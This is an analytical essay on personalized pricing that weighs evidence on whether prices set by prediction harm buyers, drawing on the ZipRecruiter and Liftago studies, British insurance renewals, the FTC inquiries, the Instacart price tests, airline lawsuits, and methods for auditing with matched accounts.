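Two-thirds was the accuracy above which the subscriber did better as a refuser, and above which the seller profited from the adversarial offer with $3 in the boxes. Few of the published results use a measure that can be compared directly with this threshold, but some can be converted if scores follow bell curves. An AUC of 0.73 is then equivalent to two-thirds. For correlations, imagine that the seller only wants to know whether a person is above or below the middle of the population. With a correlation of r, it will be right with probability

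1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which reaches two-thirds when r is 0.5.

| Prediction | About whom | Situation | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming a Lazada voucher | Individuals | Familiar shop | 75% |
| The same, without training on Lazada's data | Individuals | New shop | 70% |
| Buying on Tmall, from a language model | Individuals | New shop | 58% |
| Digital twins' answers | Individuals | New questions | 56% |
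| Interest in new personal care products | Averages | New products | No equivalent for individuals |

Machines can therefore pass the threshold for some choices in familiar settings, and sometimes in new ones. The twins fall well short. Deng and colleagues' figure of 67% for pairs of advertising claims is borderline, and part of it comes from claims that most people prefer. A machine that always predicts the popular choice, like one that always predicts that nobody buys, can often be right but is wrong about everyone who chooses differently.

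Another reason for caution about the vouchers is that a person who redeems one might have bought the product anyway. To decide whether to offer the subscriber $10, the company needs to know whether he would cancel at $15, which is a question about willingness to pay. Since only one price matters here, the company can turn this into an ordinary prediction by quoting $15 to a random sample of subscribers, recording who cancels, and training a program on the results. Machines are best at predicting repeated behavior, such as cancellations by people with long records, so an accuracy above two-thirds is plausible. It is much less plausible for a new customer, a new product, or an estimate of the exact amount someone would pay.

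### How a seller profits from weak predictions

A seller doesn't have to pass the threshold to make money. Suppose an offer earns a shop an extra 10 cents per customer, on average, from half its customers and loses it 10 cents per customer from the other half, who would have bought anyway. If the shop sends the offer to everyone, it gains nothing. But if a program can identify each kind of customer with 55% accuracy, the shop can send the offer only to those the program classifies as profitable. Of every 100 recipients, 55 bring in an extra 10 cents each and 45 cost the shop 10 cents each, so the shop gains a dollar, or one cent per offer.

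If the shop sends 50 million offers, it gains $500,000. Chance hardly affects the total. Even if the profit per customer typically varies by $3, 300 times the average gain, the total typically varies by only about $21,000. The program is wrong about 45% of the recipients, and none of them would have reason to think the shop had foreseen their choice.

The accuracy a seller needs depends on what its mistakes cost. The pharmacy's $2 coupon raised expected revenue from an occasional customer by 80 cents but lowered it from a regular by $1.82. If the pharmacy has equal numbers of each, and its program is equally accurate about both, the program must be right about 69% of the time for the pharmacy to gain by sending coupons to everyone classified as occasional. With a less accurate program, the pharmacy could still profit by sending coupons only to the customers with the highest scores. If 80%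 of those customers were in fact occasional, it would gain an average of about 28 cents per coupon, even if the program did little better than chance on everyone else.

A seller can also test whether its predictions are profitable without checking any individual prediction. It can use the program for a random group of customers and compare the group's total spending with everyone else's. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) describes such a test on a large advertising platform. When someone clicked an ad, a program predicted whether they were more likely to buy on the advertiser's website or in its app, and sent them there. Over three weeks, this raised the platform's measure of value to advertisers by 0.42% compared with sending everyone to the website. An earlier version had raised it by 0.06%. Over a billion clicks a day were eligible, so even the smaller gain could be worth having. However,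 the platform could not tell which people it had sent to the wrong place.

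## Who gains and who loses when prices follow predictions

A shop can compare groups of customers to find out whether predictions raise its profit. To find out whether customers lose, researchers also have to estimate what people would be willing to pay and choose which prices to compare. The accusation that sellers systematically extract value could mean that buyers as a group lose, that most buyers lose, or that the losses fall on people who are poor, are ill or have few alternatives.

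These tests can give conflicting results. If a seller cuts the price by $1 for nine customers and raises it by $20 for a tenth, who still buys, consumer surplus falls by $11 although 90% of the customers gain. The loss is worse if the tenth customer is a patient who needs medicine than if it is a bank, but neither the total nor the head count reflects that difference.

### ZipRecruiter's price experiments

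The fullest field evidence comes from Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the study that CCIA cites. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that helps employers find job applicants, and studied small firms with one to three jobs to fill, which had been paying $99 a month. New customers had to describe themselves and the job before seeing a price, so ZipRecruiter already had the data to personalize it.

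In September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted each of 7,867 new firms one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share of firms that bought only from 24% to 18%, so ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than it could. Dubé and Misra then modeled each firm's chance of buying at a price p as

1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp)),

where a reflects how much the firm wants the service and b, normally a negative number, reflects how strongly it reacts to price. Both depend on the firm's answers to 12 questions, which the researchers coded as 133 variables. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the best price for each firm is the one that maximizes p times the chance of buying.

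The model predicted individual firms' decisions poorly. It was correct for 76.9% of decisions in a sample the researchers had held back. But averaged over the ten prices, about 77% of firms didn't buy, so always predicting no purchase would have been about as accurate.

The predictions were still worth money. The best uniform price was $327, which would bring in $39.01 per prospective customer. Personalized prices would bring in $46.57, 19% more than the best uniform price and 86% more than under the old price of $99. The personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. The highest are for firms whose estimated b is close to zero, meaning that price seems to have little effect on whether they buy. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price ZipRecruiter had tested, so the model was extrapolating for those firms.

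ZipRecruiter capped the personalized prices at $499, the most its managers were willing to charge, and tested them on new customers in October and November 2015 alongside uniform prices of $99 and $249. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices, very close to the $41.05 the model had predicted. The 10% advantage of personalized prices over $249 is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if personalization had no effect.

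The second experiment confirmed the predictions of revenue and of how many firms would buy, but the estimates of consumer surplus still depend on the demand model.

### Choosing the price to compare with

Dubé and Misra report that over 60% of customers would benefit from personalized prices. That is the share who would pay less than $327, a price that ZipRecruiter had never charged. The result changes with the comparison:

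| Prices compared | Revenue per prospective customer | Consumer surplus | Customers who pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, no cap, with $327 | Up 19% | Down 25% | 63% |
| Personalized, $499 cap, with $327 | Up 8% | Down 2% | 63% |
| Personalized, $499 cap, with $249 | Up 10% | Down 11% | Fewer than half |
| Personalized, no cap, with $99 | Up 86% | Down 47% | None |

The last estimate of consumer surplus comes from the working-paper version, Dubé and Misra (2017), which put the loss in the first row at 23%. The share for $249 follows from the median personalized price of $277, which means more than half of the firms would pay over $249.

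The cap accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows. Per prospective customer, it reduces buyers' loss from about $24 to about $2 and ZipRecruiter's gain from less than $8 to about $3. The estimate that personalization costs buyers a quarter of their surplus therefore depends mainly on prices that nobody had tested and that the company refused to charge.

The best baseline for judging what buyers would gain from a ban on personalized pricing is $249, the price ZipRecruiter actually charged when it didn't personalize. It raised its price to $249 for everyone a month after the first experiment and kept that base price until at least May 2021. Compared with that baseline, buyers as a group lose 11% under personalized pricing, and most of them pay more. Dubé and Misra defend a $327 baseline by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned what its customers would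 pay and raised its price anyway. This is a good reason not to use $99, because most of the increase came from a randomized trial that needed no personal data, so a ban wouldn't have prevented it. But it doesn't justify using $327 instead of the $249 that the company actually charged.

Someone who cares about equality might still prefer the personalized prices. Dubé and Misra calculate averages that give more weight to buyers with little surplus, including the geometric mean, which for two buyers is the square root of the product of their surpluses. If two buyers have surpluses of $10 and $90, the ordinary average is $50 and the geometric mean is $30. If personalization changes these amounts to $20 and $60, the ordinary average falls to $40 but the geometric mean rises to about $35. For ZipRecruiter's customers, the geometric mean is 1% higher under uncapped personalized prices than under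 a uniform price of $327, and 1% lower under capped personalized prices than under a uniform price of $249. A third average, which gives even more weight to buyers with little surplus, is higher under personalized prices in both comparisons.

However, these buyers were companies. Small firms hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, and firms offering generous job benefits were the most likely to lose. CCIA describes the result as showing that over 60% of "individual consumers" pay less, then discusses a single mother ordering groceries. The experiment can't show how personalized pricing would affect her. Dubé and Misra say that research on household goods, and on consumers with different incomes, remains to be done. Their estimates also leave out rival sellers and any backlash from customers who discover that others pay less.

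### When limiting the data makes buyers worse off

A privacy law might let a seller personalize prices but forbid it to use certain facts. Dubé and Misra sorted ZipRecruiter's data into six groups, such as the job's state, category and benefits, and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. Buyers as a whole did worse under every combination than at $327, by 13% to 30%. But using more data didn't always increase the loss. When ZipRecruiter could use only job benefits, consumer surplus was almost $1 per prospective customer lower than when it could also use the type of company and the number of openings.

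The five buyers who would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3 illustrate this. Suppose the seller knows only that the $10, $4 and $3 buyers belong to one group and the $8 and $6 buyers to another. It earns most by charging the first group $10 and the second $6, which leaves consumer surplus of $2. If it then learns which member of the first group would pay $10, it cuts the price to $3 for the other two, and consumer surplus rises to $3. Buyers gain because the seller can now identify who would not pay the high price. Consumer surplus would be higher still, at $6, if the seller charged everyone a uniform price of $6.

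Letting ZipRecruiter use the state or the job category reduced consumer surplus. A rule limiting the data sellers can use could therefore help or hurt buyers depending on which facts it covers, and a regulator would have trouble knowing which in advance. All 62 combinations left buyers worse off than the best uniform price, so these results are a stronger argument against partial restrictions than against a complete ban on personalized pricing.

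### Taxi riders in Prague

The other detailed study is of Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague. When a rider requests a trip, Liftago asks nearby taxi drivers, typically four, to bid for it. The rider sees the bids and waiting times, then picks one or declines them all. Someone who often pays extra for a faster car reveals how much they dislike waiting. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids to estimate how sensitive each rider was to price and to waiting. On average, riders would pay about $13 to avoid an hour's wait, and the top quarter valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter.

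No rider in the study faced a personalized price. Liftago takes a 10% fee and lets drivers set the price. Buchholz and colleagues simulated what would happen if Liftago set fares and drivers' pay itself, using the drivers' bids to estimate how much it would have to pay them. The simulation covered the most common route between 7 p.m. and midnight.

| | Current auction | Uniform pricing | Personalized pricing | Pricing by waiting time |
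|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 | $6.51 |
| Platform's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,262,000 | $1,179,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $293,000 | $249,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 | $751,000 |

Compared with uniform pricing, where fares reflect the drivers' costs but not the rider's habits, personalized pricing raises the platform's profit by about 8% and the drivers' by 13%, and lowers consumer surplus by between 2% and 3%. Compared with the current auction, it lowers riders' surplus by 35%, but $370,000 of the $387,000 loss comes from letting the platform set prices rather than from its use of personal data. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a summary by the researchers, concludes that the platform's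 market power is a greater threat to riders than its data.

In this simulation, the data add little to the platform's incentive to take control of prices. The platform would gain $754,000 by setting uniform prices and only another $91,000 by personalizing them. The simulation assumes that drivers don't leave when their pay falls. This is more realistic for Liftago, which provides a small part of most drivers' income, than it would be for a larger platform.

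Personalized fares leave 62.5% of riders better off than uniform pricing does. Among the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, surplus nearly triples, probably from a low base, since many of them would decline a ride at the uniform fare. Among the least sensitive, it falls by half. The median fare for completed rides rises from $6.17 to $6.57 even though most riders gain. This can happen because riders who accept high fares complete more of the rides.

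The study doesn't establish whether the losers can afford the higher fares. Someone who hardly reacts to the fare may be well paid or may have no other way to get home. The estimates also describe riders' lasting habits, so they can't show what would happen if an app detected an emergency, the case that worries consumer advocates most.

In the last column of the table, the platform charges more for faster cars but offers the same terms to everybody. Riders do slightly better than under uniform pricing, and the platform earns nearly all of the small extra profit it could get from knowing how much each rider dislikes waiting. It can't get the larger profit that comes from knowing how sensitive each rider is to price.

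### Netflix and browsing histories

Early research gave sellers little reason to personalize prices, because age, income and similar facts were poor guides to what people would pay. In *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data*, Shiller (2016) asked whether web browsing was a better guide. He used 2006 records of 61,312 computer users' visits to 4,788 websites, and worked out who subscribed to Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail. He estimated that Netflix could have raised its profit by 0.30% if it had personalized prices using demographic data alone, and by 14.55% if it had used browsing data as well. The published version, Shiller (2020), gives 0.25% and 12.99%.

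In the 2016 version, consumer surplus falls by 1.79% and some people pay almost twice as much as others for the same plan. People who visited Amazon or Wikipedia would have paid more, which few subscribers would have guessed. But Netflix's prices didn't vary in the data, so Shiller couldn't observe how people reacted to a change. He inferred their reaction by assuming that Netflix had already chosen its prices to maximize profit. ZipRecruiter's managers had set a price less than a third of the most profitable one, which shows how wrong such an assumption can be. Shiller's results are therefore better evidence that browsing data can distinguish people than of how much consumers would lose.

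### Coupons for people who need persuading

Personalized discounts have had much larger trials. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, worked with an American online retailer of home decor that emails its customers a coupon every day for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off. Their program uses 61 facts about a customer's purchases, browsing and response to earlier coupons to estimate the chance that the customer will buy with each discount. It then picks the discount v that maximizes

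(1 − λv) × the chance of buying.

When λ is 1, this is the expected revenue from an order of standard size. On days when the program would otherwise exceed the discount budget, a manager raises λ, which makes large coupons rarer.

In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly divided over 20 million customers between this program and its old one, which gave similar coupons to everyone in a broad cluster. Over 11 days, revenue was 4.5% higher and profit 5.6% higher with the new program. The new program sent 12% more coupons for 12% off, but revenue from orders using them tripled, which suggests that it was sending them to people who would have bought anyway. It sent 3% more coupons for 20% off, and revenue from those rose 21%. In the terms of the pharmacy example, it was reserving the big discounts for customers whose behavior they would change.

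Baek and colleagues didn't measure consumer surplus. The new program in their trial had the same discount budget as the old one but shifted discounts to people who needed persuading to buy, and these customers gain less from a discount. With a 20% coupon on a $100 order, a customer who would have paid $100 gains $20, while one who would have paid at most $85 gains only $5. If the total discounts customers redeemed also stayed about the same, the shift probably reduced what customers as a group gained from them, even though more people bought.

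The largest coupons tended to go to people who clicked on emails, kept returning to their shopping carts and had used coupons before. Some of them were probably short of money, but the program rewarded the habit of looking for bargains. A poor customer with no time to read marketing emails could easily have received 12% off while a richer one with more patience received 20%. Even a bargain hunter would tend to get a smaller coupon after a large one, because customers who had recently seen a big discount responded less to the next.

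*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows how researchers can sometimes use sales figures to put limits on the change in consumer surplus, without estimating a demand curve, when a seller switches from a uniform price to different prices for different groups. Suppose a monopolist with no costs sells 100 units at $10, then splits its customers into two groups and sells 50 units to the first at $11 and 80 to the second at $7. It earns $550 from the first group. If more than 55 people in that group would have bought at $10, it would have earned more by leaving their price alone. So at least 45 of the original 100 buyers are in the second group. They save $3 each, or at least $135 in total, while the first group loses at most $55. Consumers as a whole are therefore at least $80 better off, and the exact formula raises this minimum to about $83.

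If the seller instead sold 50 units at $12 and 70 at $8, the figures would fit either a gain or a loss. The method also assumes that demand stayed the same and that the old price was the most profitable uniform price, but ZipRecruiter's $99 was not its most profitable uniform price. Because the method adds everyone's gains and losses together, it can't show whether the people who lost were poor.

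### Insurance customers who seldom switch

The best evidence about vulnerable buyers comes from British home and car insurance. Insurers there predicted which customers were unlikely to leave and charged them more, the opposite of a retention offer. According to *General insurance pricing practices*, an interim report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk. The comparison is with people of similar risk, so differences in the cost of insuring them don't explain the higher prices.

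The FCA estimated that one in three of the people paying high prices was potentially vulnerable. This figure would be more informative alongside the share among customers who paid less. Income gives a clearer comparison. LondonLovesBusiness reports that, among people who bought combined buildings and contents cover, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who paid high premiums were also less likely to understand insurance products or know how renewing affected their price.

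Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than a new customer would pay. In home insurance, the average price gap between existing and new customers then fell from £95.38 to £49.17. In car insurance, existing customers are safer drivers on average, so they should pay less. They had been paying only £20.76 less than new customers, and the difference grew to £109.19. Prices for new customers rose in both markets, so people who regularly switched insurers for introductory deals probably lost some of their advantage.

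Chan and colleagues estimate that car insurance became £6.63 cheaper per policy after the change than it would otherwise have been. This suggests that loyal customers had been paying for more than other people's discounts, which would have left the average price unchanged. One possible reason is that insurers had been spending heavily to win customers from each other. The FCA had put the cost of attracting new business at £2.3 billion a year, which all customers ultimately paid. The estimated savings are uncertain, ranging from £163 million to £3 billion in total over ten years, and Chan and colleagues found no significant effect on home insurance prices. The new rules also made it easier to cancel automatic renewals, so the price rule may not explain the whole reduction.

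### Applying the three tests

Each study can answer only some of the questions that the charge of extraction raises.

| Evidence | Do buyers as a group lose? | Do most buyers lose? | Do losses fall on the vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter | Yes, by 2% to 25% against a profitable uniform price | No against $327; yes against $249 | Can't say; the buyers were companies |
| Liftago | Yes, by 2% to 3% against uniform pricing | No | Can't say; it compares sensitivity to price and waiting |
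| Netflix | Yes, by about 2% | Can't say from the range of prices | Can't say from browsing habits |
| Home decor coupons | Probably, but unmeasured | Can't say | Can't say |
| British insurance | Probably for cars; unclear for homes | Can't say; 6 million paid high prices | Yes, for one type of home cover |

The critics are right that the total falls, but three of the estimates put the loss at only about 2%. That is far from the outcome under perfect price discrimination. Even with all its data and no cap, ZipRecruiter would have made only 30% of the profit possible under perfect price discrimination.

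Defenders of personalized pricing are right about the number of losers if the alternative is the most profitable uniform price. That comparison favors personalized pricing, because a company that doesn't personalize may charge less than the most profitable uniform price, as ZipRecruiter did. Most buyers can also gain a little while a minority loses much more, as happened in both studies that counted winners.

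The evidence on vulnerability comes from insurance, where sellers predicted which customers wouldn't shop around, whether because they were rich and busy or because the product confused them. ZipRecruiter's model instead identified firms that valued the service highly, which tended to be those offering generous benefits. When sellers predict how much customers value something, the higher prices tend to fall on those who can afford them, but when they predict who won't look elsewhere, some of the people charged more may be unable to afford it.

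## How far sellers now price by prediction

British insurers charged millions of loyal customers more, and ZipRecruiter and an American home decor retailer tried personalized prices and coupons on real buyers. These cases show that sellers can price by prediction, but not how many do. For most other companies, the evidence is suppliers' sales claims, price differences that could have other causes, and accusations that the companies deny.

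### What pricing firms told the FTC

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to hand over information about tools for targeting prices. PYMNTS's *FTC Investigating Companies’ Use of Personal Data to Set Prices* lists them as Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, JPMorgan Chase, Task Software, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, an FTC official said that all eight had marketed such tools and that the agency wasn't accusing any of them of bad practice.

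The FTC staff published early findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of the eight companies. The six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies, online casinos and lease-to-own marketplaces for people who struggle to get credit. Some clients sold only to other businesses, and the tools that can produce a price within milliseconds were designed for them.

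Some of the tools could record how far down a page a shopper scrolled, which product name they highlighted with the mouse and how much of a video they watched. A client could combine this with its own sales records and data from brokers, then attach the resulting profile to an email address or a cookie. According to the documents, clients could also target people by fondness for coupons, loyalty, the price range of past purchases or "willingness to pay". A seller would need this kind of information to make a Newcomb-like offer.

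The staff described what the tools can do, but they didn't say how many of the 250 clients set prices for individuals, and they gave no example of a real customer who paid more or less as a result. They wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices. Several suppliers claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed gains in margins of 1% to 4%. Even if these claims are accurate, they aren't evidence of individual pricing, because a chain could get the same gains by setting better prices for whole stores without any personal data.

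The law firm BCLP observed in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that a companion paper added little because it was a roundup of past articles. The FTC told the public that retailers "frequently use" personal information to tailor prices to individuals, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025), but the staff findings don't measure how often they do.

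Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, had voted for the study. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he said at the time that consumers might see personalized pricing as unfair even if it was legal. But in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out the findings to get a press release before President Trump took office. He argued that publishing hypothetical cases instead of "robust factual findings" could damage trust in the FTC's studies and make companies less willing to cooperate with them.

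Ferguson was right that the findings were thin. But he became chair three days later, and within the week the FTC had withdrawn its request for the public to describe their experiences of surveillance pricing. It had planned to accept comments until April 17. Another commissioner, Bedoya, complained that Ferguson had closed several such requests and "shut them out". Shoppers' comments couldn't have shown how common the practice was, but they might have given the staff real cases to investigate.

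### The Instacart price tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that Instacart, which sells groceries online for supermarkets, showed shoppers different prices for the same items. Groundwork tested Instacart with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. The volunteers in each test put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers discarded incomplete and incorrect entries, which left prices from 193 people.

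Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The differences partly canceled out over a whole basket, according to Groundwork Collaborative's totals.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
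|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average difference at about 7%, and calculates that this could cost a household of four around $1,200 a year. A household would lose that much only if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random in each new test, most of the difference would average out over a year for a regular customer.

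The gaps also don't show whether the tests raised or lowered prices. Instacart said that most customers see a standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave a minority of shoppers a discount. At the Ohio Target, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, so the others may have paid extra.

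Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. The evidence mostly supports this. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store, and their prices varied in the same way as those of volunteers who joined by video, so their locations can't explain the variation. But the researchers didn't ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, and they couldn't test the effect of traits they hadn't recorded.

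Instacart had the means to personalize prices. In 2022 it bought Eversight, which makes software for price experiments, and Groundwork Collaborative quotes company material saying that experiments could take account of household income, purchase history and other traits. Instacart also acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to choose who gets discounts. Its denial therefore covers the price tests but not these discounts, which can also change what a customer pays.

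The researchers also found that shoppers offered the same price were sometimes shown different original prices. At a Safeway in Washington, every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out original price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Some people appeared to be saving 30 cents and others 60 cents. The researchers couldn't tell why the original prices differed.

After the investigation, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform and conceded that the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations. It announced the decision on December 22, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Retailers had been able to run the tests since 2023, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. Stores can still charge different prices at different locations, and promotions and discounts continue.

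If Instacart's account is correct, the prices in the tests weren't Newcomb-like offers, because a shopper who saw eggs at $4.79 got that higher price by chance and nobody had predicted how she would respond. Random tests can still lead to personalized prices, as ZipRecruiter's did. Instacart's chief executive told investors that its software helped work out which product categories customers were most price-sensitive about. A retailer can use that information to set the same price for everyone.

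### The television in the parking lot

Target's app showed a 55-inch Samsung television for $499.99, but the price rose to $599.99 when reporters from KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, drove into the parking lot of a nearby Target (*The Target app price switch*). The Associated Press (2019) reported on February 8 that Target had already changed the app in response.

KARE 11 picked ten other products at random and found that four cost more in the app once the reporters entered the store. The increases were $2 for a watch band, $40 and $148 for two vacuum cleaners, and $72 for a child's car seat. The apps of Macy's, Best Buy and Walmart showed no such changes.

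Target replied that its app displayed store prices inside a store and online prices elsewhere, and that it would match the lower price for anyone who asked. George John, a marketing professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the more reasonable explanation was that people who had come to the store had shown they were committed to buying and would pay more. Both accounts could be true, since a retailer may charge more in its stores because customers there can't leave for a competitor as easily as they can online.

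Even on John's account, Target predicted only that people near a store would pay more than people at home. Two customers standing side by side with location tracking on would presumably have seen the same price, whatever their incomes or past purchases. A customer could get the online price by turning off the app's access to their location. Being in the parking lot caused the higher price, so this wasn't a Newcomb problem.

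The updated app labeled each price as "online" or "in-store". California prosecutors later took Target to court in a case about overcharging and misleading statements about prices. A March 2022 judgment ordered Target to pay $5 million in civil penalties (Macey 2022, *Settlement*). Target settled without admitting that it had broken the law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it also agreed to stop using a phone's location to trigger changes in the app, and to say whether each advertised price applied online or in stores. Target could still charge different prices online and in stores.

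### Airlines, ride-hailing and renewals

The accusations against airlines are more recent and harder to check. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in the summer of 2025 that the airline was using tools from the Israeli company Fetcherr to help price about 3% of the flights it sold. Eight people have sued Delta, Fetcherr and the travel technology company Sabre in a federal court in Georgia, according to *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026). They allege that Delta gives customers' data to Fetcherr and Sabre, whose systems decide what fares people see. They also say Delta breaks its privacy policy's promise to offer the lowest applicable published fare.

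In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Delta obtains information from public records, financial institutions and credit checking agencies, as well as data on people's internet activity. If so, Delta could use these data to personalize fares, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that it did. Delta told Novak that it has never used a fare product that targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data, and that it isn't testing or planning one. This denial is broad, but it might not cover prices for groups of customers. Bastian's 3% doesn't show that Delta personalizes fares, because the airline may use the tools only for dynamic pricing.

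JetBlue faces a similar suit. In *JetBlue Surveillance Pricing Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*, Levine (2026) writes that the plaintiffs accuse the airline of tracking visitors to its website and feeding their data into its pricing algorithms, and that JetBlue denies this. Levine writes for a website that publicizes class actions, so his account is better evidence of the plaintiffs' claims than of JetBlue's practices.

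The familiar examples of personalized pricing in ride-hailing are still hypothetical, such as Novak's example in which Uber charges a rider more because their phone battery is running out. The Liftago study in Prague used real rides but only simulated the personalized fares.

Insurance renewals provide much stronger evidence than subscriptions, because the FCA could examine British insurers' prices alongside the risk of each policy. When a subscriber starts to cancel and gets a discount, the company may have predicted that he would leave, or it may give the same discount to everyone who clicks the cancel button. In the second case, the click causes the discount and the company needs no prediction.

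American regulators may soon have better evidence. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC, under its chair, Ferguson, ordered JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices. The FTC also asked companies that employ gig workers how they set each worker's pay. Delta has 45 days to respond, according to 95.5 WSB's *FTC seeks answers from Delta about how it sets flight prices* (2026). The earlier study, which Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration shelved, sought information from suppliers of pricing tools, whereas these orders go to companies that know what their customers paid.

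The House Oversight Committee (2026) has opened its own inquiry into the practice. In September it asked the FTC for a briefing on the agency's draft policy, whose examples are also hypothetical.

### How an audit with matched accounts works

A customer sees one price and can't tell what it would have been if the seller had known less about her. She could ask a friend to search for the same flight, but if the friend searches ten minutes later, someone may already have bought the last cheap seat. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), an account of the Instacart tests for a United Nations working group, describes how volunteers avoided this problem by shopping for the same products at the same store and time. But the volunteers still differed from one another in many ways, so no one could tell from a difference in their prices what had caused it.

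Auditors can use matched accounts to try to isolate the cause of a price difference. Suppose an auditor suspects that a hotel site charges more to people with expensive phones. She creates pairs of accounts with the same address, age and browsing history, then randomly chooses which account in each pair will use an expensive phone. Both accounts search for the same room at the same moment. She also runs some pairs with identical phones to see how often prices differ for reasons unrelated to the customer. If accounts with expensive phones get higher prices on average, and identical accounts don't show a similar gap, the phone is probably the reason.

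Random price tests make such effects hard to detect. Suppose the site charges either $100 or $110 for the room, and accounts with cheap phones have a 50% chance of getting the higher price. If an expensive phone raises that chance to 60%, it adds only $1 to the average price. The auditor would need nearly 400 accounts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The Instacart investigation had 193 usable entries. With that many accounts, split evenly between the two kinds, she would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if an expensive phone raised the probability of the higher price to about 70%. The Instacart researchers could therefore have missed a modest effect of age or income.

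New accounts are also a poor test of predictions that depend on long records. A seller that charges loyal customers more won't recognize an account from last week as loyal. An auditor can build up a history by browsing and buying for months, but this is expensive, and the seller may notice that the account behaves like a bot. Volunteers have real histories, but two people whose histories differ in only one respect are hard to find. Recruiting volunteers is also hard, and more than half of the 437 in the Instacart study produced no usable data.

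Even a careful audit can miss price differences if it checks only listed prices. Someone who compared prices only on the home decor retailer's website could have found them identical for everyone and missed the coupons it sent by email. An auditor has to compare the checkout price for each account after applying every offer sent to it.

A price difference between accounts doesn't show that the seller is predicting willingness to pay, since a higher price in one postcode may reflect the cost of delivery. An auditor can reduce this problem by varying something that shouldn't affect the seller's costs, such as whether the customer has previously left the item in a shopping cart. A regulator with legal power to demand records can more simply look at the data that went into the price and the instructions the seller gave its software.

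### How common the practice is

None of the well-known figures measures the share of sellers that personalize prices. The 74% from the Instacart investigation is a share of grocery items in tests that the company describes as random. Delta's 3% is the share of flights on which it used an AI pricing tool, and such a tool can work without personal data. The FTC staff's count of 250 clients includes businesses that may have used the tools only to set store-wide prices, and it excludes sellers that built their own tools or bought them from other suppliers.

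The evidence is much stronger for personalized discounts than for personalized base prices. The home decor retailer's trial involved over 20 million customers, and both Instacart and the retail trade groups acknowledge that companies can use customers' data to target promotions. British insurers set individual base prices before the 2022 rules, and ZipRecruiter did so in its experiment, but there is no comparable proof that American supermarkets, airlines or ride-hailing companies do.

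The difference between setting individual prices and targeting coupons matters less to buyers than the companies' denials suggest. A company that truthfully denies setting individual prices may still be giving coupons to the customers it predicts wouldn't buy without them.

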